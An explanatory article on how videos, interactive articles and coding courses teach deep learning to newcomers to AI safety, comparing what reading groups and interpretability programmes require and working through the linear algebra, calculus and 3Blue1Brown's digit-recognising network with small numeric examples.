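# Visual and interactive explainers of deep learning as preparation for AI safety study

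## What newcomers to AI safety need to know about neural networks, and where they are sent to learn it

Explainers of deep learning are videos, web articles and browser tools that teach non-specialists how neural networks work. Deep learning means training neural networks with many layers, and nearly all current AI systems are built with it, including chatbots such as ChatGPT. People who take up AI safety, the field concerned with keeping AI systems from causing serious harm, often come from other subjects, and an explainer is frequently the first item on their reading list. The usual choice is a series of animated videos by 3Blue1Brown, Grant Sanderson's YouTube channel. Other learners use the interactive articles of the online journal Distill, browser tools that display a language model's calculations, or courses in which they program a network themselves.

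How much a newcomer needs to learn from such material depends on what they plan to do with it. A student who wants to follow an argument about whether an AI system might deceive its developers needs a rough picture of how developers train the system. A researcher who wants to look inside the system for signs of deception has to work with the numbers it computes.

### Networks, parameters and training

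A neural network is a calculation with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training adjusts the parameters until the calculation gives good answers on a set of examples.

*How Does AI Learn?* (Jones, 2024) introduces gradient descent with an estate agent who wants to price houses. The agent knows the floor space and sale price of some past houses and draws a line through them, y = ax + b, where x is the floor space, y is the price, and a and b are the parameters. The agent starts with random values for a and b and adds up how far the points lie from the line, a total called the loss. The agent then nudges a up a little and down a little, keeps whichever change lowers the loss, does the same with b, and repeats. The rate at which the loss changes as one parameter changes is the gradient, so the procedure is called gradient descent. The final line gives a price of roughly £300,000 for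 a house of 40 square metres.

Jones points out in a note that a statistician could fit a straight line directly with a formula. Gradient descent is useful for larger calculations. In these, the computer works backwards from the error at the output and obtains every gradient in one sweep, instead of nudging the parameters one by one. This method is known as backpropagation.

A network consists of neurons, units that each compute a weighted sum of their inputs and add a constant, the bias. The result is the neuron's activation, which the neurons in the next layer take as input. The weights and biases are the network's parameters. Jones asks the reader to write out the formula for a network with two inputs x and y, two neurons in the middle and one at the output:

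output = g(ax + cy + e) + h(bx + dy + f) + i

The network has nine parameters, but multiplying out the brackets gives (ga + hb)x + (gc + hd)y + (ge + hf + i), a flat plane that three parameters could describe, so the middle layer adds nothing. Jones explains in a footnote that a working network also passes each neuron's sum through a simple non-linear function, such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Without this step, a network can't fit data that no plane fits, and the claim in his main text that a network with enough parameters can approximate any continuous function doesn't hold. Readers who only want to know that training lowers an error by changing numbers don't need this detail, but a network built from the main text alone could only fit a plane.

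The largest models have billions or even trillions of parameters (Jones, 2024). Nobody chooses the individual values, and the finished model comes with no explanation of what it computes. Interpretability research tries to work this out, and it requires newcomers to know more about neural networks than any other part of AI safety does.

### Tokens and transformers

A language model is a neural network first trained to continue text. Jones turns this into the same kind of problem as the house prices by taking a snippet from the internet, giving the network the first four words, and making the fifth the right answer. Each word gets a number, since a network works only on numbers. He adds that real models use tokens instead of words and lists of numbers instead of single ones. A token is a piece of text that the model handles as one unit, such as a common word or part of a rare one.

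Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design that dates from 2017. The model first looks up an embedding for each token, a list of numbers (a vector) that represents the token. The vectors then pass through alternating attention layers, which move information from earlier tokens to later ones, and MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers, which process each token's vector separately through a large set of neurons. Each layer adds its output to the token's vector, and the model uses the last token's final vector to compute a probability for every possible next token.

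A language model given the text "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" has to predict the next token from the vector at "of". That word alone gives no hint of Paris, so attention layers have to bring in information from the earlier tokens. In GPT-type models, a token's vector can draw on earlier tokens but not later ones. To write a whole answer, the model appends one token to the text, runs again, and repeats this until the answer is complete.

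### Four ways of teaching it

Most newcomers encounter animated videos first. Sanderson makes his with manim, a programming library he wrote for the purpose. The programmer Willison (2024) called Sanderson's video on attention by far the clearest explanation of the topic he had seen. A video presents a fixed example in a fixed order, so viewers cannot try a different input, and the format has no built-in way to check their understanding.

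An interactive article, or explorable explanation, is a web text whose figures the reader can change, for example by dragging a slider to see how the result depends on it. Distill published the best-known examples in machine learning. A browser tool has much less text and displays the steps of a whole model. One learner's published study notes, *Transformers*, recommend Brendan Bycroft's *LLM Visualization* straight after two 3Blue1Brown videos on the subject. This order is sensible because users of the tool need to know already what the steps are for.

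In a code-along course, the learner writes a working network step by step with the teacher. One widely used example is a video of about two and a half hours by Andrej Karpathy, formerly a researcher at OpenAI, in which he builds micrograd, a small program that computes gradients. Learners who have misunderstood something tend to find out quickly, because the program crashes or the loss does not fall.

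### What reading groups and policy courses ask for

MIT AI Alignment (MAIA), a student group, runs an eight-week introductory reading group with no formal prerequisites. Participants who need preparation can take an optional week beforehand. MAIA's *Week 0* sets two objectives for that week, which are to explain at a high level how neural networks are trained and to describe the basic architecture of a transformer. The main resource is chapters 1 to 6 of 3Blue1Brown's neural network series, about two hours of video. MAIA calls a solid understanding of these chapters "fully sufficient" for both objectives and makes everything else optional, including Karpathy's micrograd video. The organisers want "conceptual understanding rather than hands-on expertise". They don't report testing whether the chapters are sufficient, but the claim is plausible because the objectives are modest.

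The chapter numbers in 3Blue1Brown's *Neural Networks* (2017) can confuse learners. The website numbers a lesson on the calculus of backpropagation as 5, but the title of the first transformer video also contains "chapter 5". MAIA's two hours and its transformer objective fit the numbering in the video titles, where chapters 1 to 4 cover networks and training, chapter 5 introduces transformers and chapter 6 explains attention. Chapter 7, on how a language model might store facts, is not part of the assignment. The organisers of a technical reading group at Brown University, BAIST (2024), likewise told participants that every chapter except the seventh was useful.

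Policy courses require less study of neural networks. The Harvard student group AISST (2025) opened the draft syllabus of its policy fellowship with the first twelve and a half minutes of the first 3Blue1Brown video, followed by computing power, chip manufacturing and national security. BASIS, a student group at Berkeley, adapted the Harvard syllabus and kept the same excerpt. *Unit 1* of BlueDot Impact's governance course requires Jones's article and a short 3Blue1Brown video on language models, while the longer videos on networks, gradient descent and transformers are optional. BlueDot Impact says it has trained more than 10,000 people since 2022, so its choices reach many newcomers. *Unit 1* of an earlier BlueDot alignment course required the first two chapters of the series.

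Some programmes, such as the student discussion group *Spring 2025 AI Safety Fellowship*, require no technical background. Others do, including the *Introductory Technical AI Safety Fellowship*, a reading group for technical students run by AISST at Harvard. For spring 2026, it took applications from people familiar with deep neural networks, gradient descent and reinforcement learning. Chapters 1 to 6 of 3Blue1Brown's series do not teach reinforcement learning, which means training a system by rewarding successful outcomes. Participants in MAIA's *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026) will need some of it too, because the programme has a week on goals that developers specify badly, and its topics include reinforcement learning from human feedback.

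BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety* is among the more advanced discussion courses. It takes 30 hours, split between reading, writing and meetings of about eight people. Applicants should understand roughly how developers train and fine-tune language models, that data, algorithms and computing power drive progress, and that "the reward function for neural networks is optimized through gradient descent". The last requirement is loosely worded. Gradient descent changes a network's parameters to reduce a loss or increase a reward, and the first stage of training a language model uses only a loss. Jones's article describes this correctly, so it is a better guide for newcomers than the course's wording.

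### What research programmes ask for

Neel Nanda leads Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, which tries to reverse-engineer the calculations inside neural networks. *A Barebones Guide to Mechanistic Interpretability Prerequisites*, by Nanda and Smith, lists what a beginner should have before starting research in the field. The first item is 3Blue1Brown, for linear algebra, as an alternative to the textbook *Linear Algebra Done Right*. The ideas that the guide says learners should understand deeply include what a basis is (a set of directions that serve as coordinate axes), that a vector space has no single correct basis, and that a matrix is a map from one vector space to another.

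Most of the remaining list is practical. Nanda and Smith want learners to know basic probability and enough calculus to see that backpropagation is the chain rule applied to functions of many variables. Learners should also know Python and have some practice with PyTorch, the programming library most researchers use to build networks. A suitable goal is to program linear regression, the method that fits the estate agent's line, to run on a graphics processor. The last item is the transformer, which learners should understand well enough to write a working copy of GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019.

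The two of them wrote this list because they think people "wildly overestimate" the skills the field requires, and they call fast.ai, a popular introductory course, more effort than necessary. Their guide is undated and now opens with a link to a newer one, but the emphasis has not changed. In *How to Become a Mechanistic Interpretability Researcher*, from September 2025, Nanda assumed basic Python and introductory machine learning and again told the reader to code a simple transformer from scratch. He allows a month at most for the basics. He also warns against spending months on papers before writing any code, and recommends chatbots for filling gaps such as the basics of PyTorch.

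The training programmes that lead to research jobs have similar requirements. ARENA (Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator) is a four- to five-week bootcamp in London in which participants program and study models. For its course from 5 October to 6 November 2026, ARENA asks for good Python and some linear algebra, calculus and probability, and gives applicants a coding test. It sends those it accepts about eight hours of preparatory reading and exercises. *Camp Pre-work (required for everyone)*, the preparation for another bootcamp, has participants train an image classifier in PyTorch before they arrive. LASR Labs, which runs research projects, looked for machine learning engineering experience and strong quantitative skills for its summer 2026 programme.

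According to ARENA's report on its previous course, it received 571 applications and 26 people finished, twelve of whom had a doctorate or were working towards one. ARENA says the programme is not entry-level, but 25 people took the optional first week on the fundamentals of neural networks and two skipped it. Most of these selected applicants had presumably seen an explainer or two, and they still wanted a week of building networks before they went further.

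### One technique at two depths

The two kinds of programme overlap in subject matter but differ considerably in what they demand of the learner. Both cover linear probes, for example, which are simple classifiers that researchers train on a network's activations to find out whether the activations carry some piece of information, such as whether a statement in the input is true. MAIA lists linear probes in its reading group's week on interpretability. Nanda lists them among the essential techniques, and wants the learner to understand each of these well enough to program it on a small model.

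A member of the reading group can discuss probes sensibly after two hours of video. They need to know that activations are numbers, that a classifier can find a pattern in them, and that finding the pattern does not prove that the network uses it. The researcher has to decide which layer and which token to take the activations from. They also need example sentences in which truth is not correlated with something easier to detect, such as length or topic, and they have to test the probe on sentences that were not in its training data. Watching videos does not teach these skills, and Sanderson does not claim to teach them.

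BlueDot Impact's two-hour course, AI Foundations, falls awkwardly between the two. BlueDot Impact describes the audience as people with no technical background beyond high-school mathematics who need to understand AI well enough "to evaluate the robustness of safety techniques". In two hours, someone might learn that fine-tuning changes a model's parameters, so further fine-tuning could undo a safe behaviour. But evaluating robustness also includes judging whether a particular probe would still work on a new model, which requires much of the background Nanda and Smith ask for.

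Accuracy matters to others besides the researchers. Someone who programs Jones's nine-parameter network without the non-linear function will find that it can fit only a plane, and will look for the reason. A person who only watches or reads gets no such correction. They bring the simplification into the discussion, where it causes problems if an argument about risk depends on a point the explainer simplified.

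## 3Blue1Brown's linear algebra and calculus videos as mathematics for interpretability

The 3Blue1Brown videos that Nanda and Smith recommend for linear algebra form a series called "Essence of linear algebra". Its contents page, 3Blue1Brown's *Linear Algebra*, lists sixteen chapters. Sanderson published fourteen of them within seven weeks in August and September 2016, then added one on Cramer's rule, a formula for solving systems of equations, in 2019 and one on computing eigenvalues in 2021. According to 3Blue1Brown's *Visual introductions to the core ideas of derivatives, integrals, limits and more*, he published fifteen lessons of "Essence of calculus" in ten days from 28 April 2017 and a sixteenth a year later.

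In *About*, Sanderson says he wants to make more people love mathematics, and he describes some of his lessons as foundational material for science undergraduates. Although he did not design his linear algebra or calculus series for machine learning, interpretability researchers constantly use four ideas from them: linear maps, the dot product, change of basis and the chain rule.

### The four ideas in small numbers

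*Linear transformations and matrices* (Sanderson, Bruns and colleagues, 2016) treats a matrix as a movement of space, whereas textbooks often introduce it as a grid of numbers with a rule for multiplication. Every vector is a point on a plane, and a transformation moves each point somewhere else. The transformation is linear if grid lines stay straight, parallel and evenly spaced and the origin stays where it is. Where the basis vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) land then determines where every other vector lands. Suppose they land on (1, −2) and (3, 0). The vector (−1, 2) is −1 times the first basis vector plus 2 times the second, so it lands on −1 × (1, −2) + 2 × (3, 0) = (5, 2). The matrix for this transformation has (1, −2) and (3, 0) as its columns.

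This way of reading columns also works for language models. An MLP layer ends with a matrix that turns the neurons' activations into a vector, which the layer adds to the residual stream, the running vector for each token. The tenth column is the vector the layer adds when the tenth neuron's activation is 1 and all the others are 0. Someone who knows only the multiplication rule could compute the layer's output but would not know to look at a column to find out what one neuron does.

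The dot product of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching coordinates, so (1, 2) · (3, 4) = 3 + 8 = 11. 3Blue1Brown's *Dot products and duality* shows that this equals the length of one vector's projection onto the other, multiplied by the other's length. The dot product is positive when the vectors point in similar directions, zero when they are perpendicular and negative when they point in opposing directions. A neuron's weighted sum is the dot product of its weights with its input, and linear probes work the same way.

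Sanderson is a little loose when he writes that the sign of the dot product shows how much two vectors align. The sign only shows whether the angle between them is smaller or larger than 90 degrees, and the size of the dot product depends on the vectors' lengths as well as the angle. The vector (1, 0) has a dot product of 1 with itself and of 10 with (10, 10), which points 45 degrees away. To measure alignment alone, researchers divide the dot product by both lengths, which gives the cosine similarity.

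Change of basis means writing the same vector in different coordinates. In 3Blue1Brown's *Change of basis*, Sanderson comments that "Space itself has no intrinsic grid" and imagines a friend, Jennifer, whose basis vectors are (2, 1) and (−1, 1). The vector (3, 2) in standard coordinates is (5/3, 1/3) in hers, because 5/3 × (2, 1) + 1/3 × (−1, 1) = (3, 2). The matrix with her basis vectors as columns translates her coordinates into the standard ones, and its inverse translates them back. The matrix of a transformation also depends on the basis. A quarter turn anticlockwise has the columns (0, 1) and (−1, 0) in standard coordinates, but (1/3, 5/3) and (−2/3, −1/3) in Jennifer's.

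The chain rule gives the rate of change when one function acts on the output of another. In 3Blue1Brown's *Visualizing the chain rule and product rule*, Sanderson draws three number lines, one for the input, one for the inner function's output and one for the final result, and follows a small nudge from line to line. If the functions triple a number and then square it, an input of 1 gives 3 and then 9, and 1.001 gives 3.003 and then about 9.018. The first step multiplies the nudge by 3 and the second by 6, so together they multiply it by 18. Backpropagation multiplies rates this way across all the layers of a network.

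In a network, however, one number usually affects the output along several routes. In Jones's nine-parameter network, x feeds both middle neurons, so its effect on the output is ga + hb, the sum of one chain-rule product for each route. The calculus series touches on functions with several inputs in its lesson on implicit differentiation, but it has no lesson on gradients or on this version of the chain rule.

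### The same activation vector in two bases

Suppose a layer with two neurons represents two features, or properties of the input: whether a text is in French and whether it contains computer code. The French direction is (0.8, 0.6) and the code direction is (−0.6, 0.8), which are perpendicular and have length 1. A French article with some code in it produces the activation vector (1, 2). The individual neuron values explain little. In the basis formed by the two features, the same vector has coordinates (2, 1), because 2 × (0.8, 0.6) + 1 × (−0.6, 0.8) = (1, 2). These coordinates show that the text is strongly French, with a smaller amount of code.

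At strength 2, a text with only French gives (1.6, 1.2), and one with only code gives (−1.2, 1.6). The second neuron is quite active in both cases because its axis matches neither feature's direction. The dot product of the activation vector with (0.8, 0.6) still recovers the strength of French exactly, whatever the amount of code. A researcher who collected the texts that activate the second neuron would find French essays next to Python scripts and might wrongly conclude that the network had mixed up the two.

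Researchers call a neuron that responds to unrelated things polysemantic. Many assume that such neurons are evidence of superposition, the storing of more features than there are dimensions. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the two are different. The layer in the French example has as many dimensions as features, so it has no superposition. Multiplication is another case. Since xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²) / 4, a small network can multiply two numbers if some of its neurons respond to x + y and others to x − y. For x = 3 and y = 2, this gives (25 − 1) / 4 = 6. A neuron that responds to x + y seems to have two meanings, although one could also call the sum a single natural quantity. The post does not demonstrate such a case in a real model, and it says superposition probably causes a substantial share of observed polysemantic neurons.

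### Privileged bases

Whether it is reasonable to expect the individual coordinates to mean something depends on what the network does with them. Suppose the next step is a dot product with the code direction, (−0.6, 0.8). For the French article, the result is −0.6 + 1.6 = 1. In the feature basis, the activation vector is (2, 1) and the code direction is (0, 1), so the dot product is again 1. The programmer's choice between the two bases doesn't affect any later calculation of this kind.

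In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) apply this argument to the residual stream. Leaving aside a rescaling step, every layer takes its input from the stream through one linear map and adds its output through another. One could therefore rotate the stream and all the matrices that connect to it, and the model would behave identically with completely different coordinates. They conclude that the stream has no privileged basis.

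The argument fails for MLP layers because of the non-linear function. ReLU turns the vector for pure code, (−1.2, 1.6), into (0, 1.6). In the feature basis the same vector is (0, 2), which ReLU would leave unchanged, so translating back gives (−1.2, 1.6). ReLU's result therefore depends on which axes it works along. A basis is privileged when something in the architecture, such as ReLU, encourages features to line up with the axes. In a transformer, according to the 2021 paper, this applies to tokens, to the activations in MLP layers and to attention patterns, the numbers that determine how much each token draws on the others.

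*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) uses the word "neuron" only for the axes of a privileged basis. It makes sense to ask what the 300th neuron of an MLP layer responds to, but the architecture gives no reason to expect that question to have an answer for the 300th coordinate of the residual stream.

Even in an MLP layer, single neurons are often hard to interpret. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) describes how functions that act on each coordinate separately may lead activations to cluster along the axes, but the 2022 paper stresses that a privileged basis does not guarantee this. The LessWrong post cites an attempt to have GPT-4 explain the neurons of GPT-2. Of about 307,000 neurons, only 5,203 (1.7 percent) received a short explanation that captured more than half of the variation in their activations. GPT-4's explanations may be partly at fault, but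 it would be unwise to assume that each neuron in a language model has one meaning.

The claim about the residual stream also needs a correction, which Elhage helped to supply. Tim Dettmers had shown that in large transformers a few coordinates of the stream take values up to 20 times larger than any other. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, looked for the cause in a model with 200 million parameters and 1,280 coordinates per token. If the features pointed in random directions, the coordinates would follow a bell curve. They measured kurtosis, which is 3 for a bell curve and larger when extreme values are common, and found values well above 3. When they rotated the vectors randomly, the kurtosis fell to almost exactly 3, so the extreme values depended on the original axes.

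However, the model did not need the axes. In a version whose rescaling step does not depend on them, rotating all the relevant matrices barely changed the loss. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah also trained models with random rotations between the layers and the stream, and these performed as well as the original. The three provisionally attribute the axes' special role to Adam, a widely used form of gradient descent that scales the update to each parameter separately and so favours the coordinates in which the computer stores the parameters. Sanderson's remark about the grid is correct for space and for the transformer's design, but a trained model can still reflect the grid its developers used.

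### The two series against the checklist

Nanda and Smith mark some of the linear algebra on their list as a bonus. The table compares the list with the contents of the two series.

| Item on the checklist | In the two series? |
|---|---|
| Basis | Yes, linear algebra chapter 2 |
| Change of basis | Yes, linear algebra chapter 13 |
| No single correct basis | Yes, linear algebra chapter 13 |
| Matrix as a linear map between spaces | Yes, linear algebra chapters 3 and 8 |
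| Eigenvalues and eigenvectors (bonus) | Yes, linear algebra chapters 14 and 15 |
| Orthonormal matrices (bonus) | No chapter |
| Singular value decomposition (bonus) | No chapter |
| Chain rule | Yes, calculus chapter 5, for one variable |
| Gradients | No lesson |
| Backpropagation as a chain rule for many variables | No, but there is a lesson in the neural network series |
| Probability, from random variables to log likelihood | No |

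The videos cover all the core linear algebra, so the recommendation is sound. But viewers who finish both series may feel well prepared and overlook the gaps.

An orthonormal basis consists of perpendicular vectors of length 1. Jennifer's basis is not orthonormal, so moving to it changes the lengths computed from coordinates. The squared length of (3, 2), the sum of its squared coordinates, is 13, but the same vector is (5/3, 1/3) in Jennifer's coordinates, and that sum is about 2.9. The French and code directions form an orthonormal basis, so (1, 2) and (2, 1) both give 5. Dot products are also preserved only when the new basis is orthonormal. A student who knows change of basis only from Jennifer's example could easily compute cosine similarities in a basis that distorts them.

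The singular value decomposition splits a matrix into input directions, amounts of stretching and output directions. The matrix with columns (3, 6) and (4, 8) stretches the input direction (0.6, 0.8) by a factor of about 11.2 and sends the perpendicular direction (−0.8, 0.6) to zero. Sanderson explains in chapter 3 that a matrix like this squashes the plane onto a line. The decomposition also identifies the input direction that is not sent to zero, and researchers want the same information about an attention head. Most heads work with only 64 or 128 dimensions of a residual stream that may have thousands, so their matrices discard most of its dimensions.

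The series does teach eigenvalues, the factors by which a matrix stretches vectors whose direction it leaves unchanged or reverses, but they do not replace singular values. Elhage and colleagues had to correct a diagram in the 2021 paper because their code applied a shortcut for eigenvalues to a calculation that depends on singular values. The corrected diagram showed more cooperation between attention heads than the original.

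Probability is likely to be the first topic learners find missing. Neither series prepares a viewer to convert a language model's loss into a probability. The usual training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct next token, averaged over many tokens. The test loss of about 3.02 in the 2023 experiments therefore means that the model typically gave the correct token a probability of about 5 percent, since e^(−3.02) ≈ 0.05.

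### From two dimensions to thousands

3Blue1Brown acknowledges in the linear algebra series that a picture of the whole moving grid gets messy even in three dimensions, and that following only the basis vectors is easier. A space with 1,280 dimensions cannot be drawn, and intuitions from the plane become unreliable there.

Two random directions in 1,280 dimensions are nearly always close to perpendicular, unlike two arrows drawn at random on paper. The typical size of their cosine similarity is one divided by the square root of the number of dimensions, which is 0.71 in the plane and 0.028 in 1,280 dimensions, where the angle is more than 88 degrees. A cosine similarity of 0.15, or an angle of 81 degrees, is therefore about five times what chance would typically produce in 1,280 dimensions, though it would look negligible on paper. Superposition depends on this abundance of nearly perpendicular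 directions. The comparison with chance is harder to make for real activations, because a few outlier coordinates like those Dettmers found can dominate a dot product and make unrelated vectors look similar.

By the same arithmetic, a feature of strength 1 that points in a random direction typically adds only about 0.028 to each of the 1,280 coordinates. It hardly shows in any single coordinate, but the dot product with the feature's direction gives 1.

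Clouds of points are also misleading. If each coordinate of a point follows a bell curve around zero, the points on a plane form a blob, and their distances from the centre vary by about half the average distance. In 1,000 dimensions, the distances vary by about 2 percent of the average, so nearly all the points lie in a thin shell around an almost empty middle.

### Watching and practising

In the chain rule lesson, Sanderson distinguishes between knowing a rule and being fluent with it, and he writes that watching and reading "will never substitute for practicing them yourself". The written lessons include some questions, such as finding the dot product of (4, 6) and (−3, 2). Similarly, a graduate course at the University of Gothenburg describes the *Essence of linear algebra* videos on its page as a supporting part that gives students an overview, and the teachers add work to make the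 students active.

Some mistakes only come up in practice. Sanderson writes vectors as columns and puts the matrix on the left, while PyTorch programs often store each token's vector as a row and put the matrix on the right. Someone who copies the matrix from the first example unchanged and multiplies with the vector on the left gets (−5, −3) instead of (5, 2). The program gives no error message, because a 2-by-2 matrix fits on either side. Nanda and Smith warn that beginners in PyTorch mostly get into trouble when they multiply arrays, and they recommend einsum, a notation in which the programmer labels each dimension. With the 2021 paper, Elhage and colleagues published exercises that had helped them build their own intuition for attention heads.

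## 3Blue1Brown's digit-recognising network, and what such a network learns

The first two chapters of Sanderson's deep learning series, from 2017, apply matrices and dot products in one small network that recognises handwritten digits. The images come from MNIST, a public collection of 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images that introductory courses have long used. Each image is a 28 × 28 grid of greyscale pixels showing a digit from 0 to 9, which the network has to identify.

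### Where the 13,002 parameters come from

3Blue1Brown's *But what is a Neural Network?*, the written version of chapter 1, describes a network with four layers. Each of the 784 input neurons holds the brightness of one pixel, from 0 for black to 1 for white. Two hidden layers of 16 neurons follow, and then ten output neurons, one for each digit. The network's answer is the digit whose output neuron has the highest activation. Sanderson says the number and size of the hidden layers are somewhat arbitrary. He chose two layers to suit his explanation, and 16 neurons because 16 fit on the screen.

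Every neuron has one weight for each unit in the layer before it, and one bias:

- Weights: 784 × 16 + 16 × 16 + 16 × 10 = 12,544 + 256 + 160 = 12,960
- Biases: 16 + 16 + 10 = 42
- Total: 13,002

More than 96 percent of the network's parameters are weights between the pixels and the first hidden layer, so most of what the network learns has to be in that one matrix. The matrix has a row for each of the layer's 16 neurons, and each row's 784 weights can be drawn as a 28 × 28 picture.

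In Simon Fraser University's *But What is a Neural Network?*, a question sheet on the video, students repeat the count of weights and biases for a network with 40,000 inputs, two hidden layers of 25 neurons and 62 outputs. The sheet correctly gives 1,002,175 weights, but lists the sum of 62 and 50 biases as 113 instead of 112.

### The hoped-for edges and loops

Sanderson explains the layers by describing how a person might break up the task. A 9 is a loop above a line, and a loop consists of several short edges. One might therefore hope that each neuron in the first hidden layer responds to a short edge, and each neuron in the second to a larger part such as a loop or a long line. The output neurons would then only have to learn which parts make up which digit.

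He also shows how weights could produce an edge detector. In a patch of nine pixels in three rows, the middle row could have weights of 1 and the other six pixels weights of −0.5. A bright line along the middle row then produces a weighted sum of 3, while an entirely bright patch produces 3 − 3 = 0. Without the negative weights, both would produce 3 and the neuron could not distinguish them. The network then adds the bias and applies the sigmoid, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. With a bias of −2, the line gives an activation of about 0.73 and the bright patch about 0.12.

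Immediately after the story, 3Blue1Brown warns that whether the final network works this way "is another question" and promises to return to it after covering training. But the edge detector that follows is so clear that viewers can easily mistake it for a description of a real neuron.

### One step of gradient descent

Chapter 2, 3Blue1Brown's *Gradient descent, how neural networks learn* (2017), explains how the network's 13,002 parameters, which start out random, get their values. Sanderson measures the error on an image by adding up the squared differences between the ten outputs and the desired ones, which are 1 for the correct digit and 0 for the others. If, for an image of a 3, the network outputs 0.2 for the 3, 0.6 for the 8 and 0.1 for each of the other eight digits, the cost of this example is 0.8² + 0.6² + 8 × 0.1² = 1.08. With outputs of 0.95 for the 3, 0.05 for the 8 and 0 elsewhere,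 the cost would be 0.005. The cost function is the average over all the training images, so it takes the 13,002 parameters and returns a single number.

Training lowers the cost, another word for the loss, by the same gradient descent that fitted the house prices. Sanderson compares this to a ball rolling into a valley. The gradient is a list with one entry for each parameter. It points in the direction that raises the cost fastest, so each step goes the opposite way. The learning rate sets the size of the step.

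Sanderson uses a gradient of (3, 1) as an example and takes it to mean that, near the current point, the first parameter matters three times as much as the second. The cost 1.5x² + 0.5y² has this gradient at x = 1, y = 1, where it equals 2. With a learning rate of 0.1, one step leads to x = 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 and y = 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, and the cost falls to about 1.14. The new gradient is (2.1, 0.9), so the next step is shorter. A learning rate of 1 would have led to x = −2 and y = 0, where the cost is 6, so a step that is too large can raise the cost.

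The ball usually settles in a valley near where it started, which Sanderson points out may not be the deepest one. He leaves backpropagation, the method for calculating the gradient efficiently, to the next chapter. In practice, each training step usually uses a small random sample of the images instead of all of them. This gives a rougher gradient with much less computation and is called stochastic gradient descent.

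### After training

The second half of *Gradient descent, how neural networks learn* reports that the trained network classifies about 96 percent of new images correctly, and that a few changes to the hidden layers raise this to 98 percent. Sanderson then asks whether the network detects edges and loops, and answers, "Well, for this one at least, not at all." Pictures of the first-layer weights look "almost random", with some loose patterns in the middle. When he feeds the network an image of random noise, it outputs a 5 as confidently as it does for a real 5.

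He attributes the confident answer to training images that contain only centred digits and a cost function that rewards only outputs close to 1 and 0. Gradient descent also never corrects the network's response to noise, because the cost function never measures it. The video shows a single noise image, which is enough to prove that such a response can happen but not to show how often. Still, the example is a useful warning about accuracy figures, because testing on more centred digits would never have revealed the problem.

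The 96 percent accuracy is normal for a network of this size. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses a very similar network in current research, with hidden layers of 13 and 11 neurons and 10,479 parameters, and reports 95.2 percent. According to *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), a linear model with no hidden layer reaches about 90 percent. A model can therefore get most of this accuracy without any intermediate parts, so a good score is little evidence that a network has learned to detect edges.

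3Blue1Brown's written lesson *Analyzing our neural network* contains a demo in which readers draw a digit and watch the neurons change. Sanderson suggests slowly extending a 3 into an 8 to find which neurons in the first hidden layer make the answer switch. He also observes that the training doesn't use information about which pixels are neighbours. If someone scrambled the 784 pixels in the same way in every image, people could no longer read the digits, but the network would train just as well, because only the order of each neuron's weights would change. Any preference for short connected lines must come from the images, in which neighbouring pixels are often bright together.

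Some of the random look is probably left over from the start of training. By the chain rule, the gradient for a first-layer weight is the pixel's brightness multiplied by a factor from the rest of the network. If a corner pixel is black in every training image, the product is always zero, and the pixel's 16 weights keep their random starting values. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, 2026) describes the same effect in small networks trained to play simple video games on a 10 × 10 grid. Squares on which an object never appeared kept their small starting weights, so a plot of the first layer shows the paddle's row in Breakout and the maze in Pac-Man. Trained first layers can be quite readable when each input has a fixed meaning, but a bright pixel in the centre of a digit image could belong to a 3, an 8 or a 1.

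### Who gets the correction

According to its timestamps, the first video, 3Blue1Brown's *But what is a neural network?*, covers the story and the edge example from 5:31 to 11:34. The correction starts 14 minutes into the second video and takes about two and a half minutes. In the written series, the lesson for chapter 2, 3Blue1Brown's *Gradient descent, how neural networks learn*, repeats the hope about edges and loops, but the correction is on a separate page.

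Courses that assign both videos usually include Sanderson's explanation that the network doesn't do what he had hoped. Wellesley College's *Introduction to Neural Nets* tells students to watch the second video up to 16:35, just after he finishes this explanation, and MAIA's preparatory week also covers it. But the excerpt in the Harvard and Berkeley policy syllabuses ends partway through the first video. Participants see his full account of what he hoped the network would do and the count of its parameters, but they won't learn that the trained network works differently unless they continue on their own.

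It isn't known how many viewers remember the story that the first layer detects edges but forget the correction. 3Blue1Brown's lessons give no figures on this, and counting exercises like Simon Fraser University's wouldn't reveal the mistake, since a student can get every number right and still believe the story. A simple test would be to ask viewers, a week after the second video, what the first hidden layer of the trained network responds to.

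In the video, Sanderson defends his approach by calling the network a starting point, the kind of technology researchers studied in the 1980s and 1990s. The approach is reasonable for teaching, because the edge story explains why anyone would want several layers and the trained weights don't. But he could have told viewers at the start of the story, instead of waiting until the next video, that this network would turn out differently.

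### Can layers do it, and do they?

Layers can build complicated detectors from simple ones. *The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026) contains a hand-built example, a network that sorts points on a plane by quadrant. Each of the four neurons in its first layer detects one property (x > 0, x < 0, y > 0 or y < 0), and neurons in the next layer combine two of these, so that one responds only where both x and y are positive. After ordinary training, a network with the same layout had only two first-layer neurons that depended mainly on one coordinate, while the other two mixed both.

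The layout of Sanderson's digit network permits edge detectors, as his example proves, but gradient descent produced other weights. The account of layers building from edges to larger shapes fits large image networks better. *Can machine learning for quantum-gas experiments be explainable?* (2026) describes simple edges and blobs in the early layers of convolutional networks and larger motifs in later layers, though single neurons rarely match single concepts. The best-known evidence comes from Distill's articles. Convolutional networks slide small grids of weights across the whole image, so unlike Sanderson's network, they use the fact that pixels have neighbours. Discussions of the edge account are clearer when the kind of network is specified.

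### Setting the weights by hand

In chapter 1, Sanderson says it is both fun and horrifying to imagine setting all 13,002 parameters by hand, so that one layer detects edges and the next detects patterns. Goworek and colleagues at the Alan Turing Institute did something very close to this when they asked a language model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, to write out the weights of a digit classifier in a single reply, without running code or seeing the images. The network had two hidden layers of 32 neurons.

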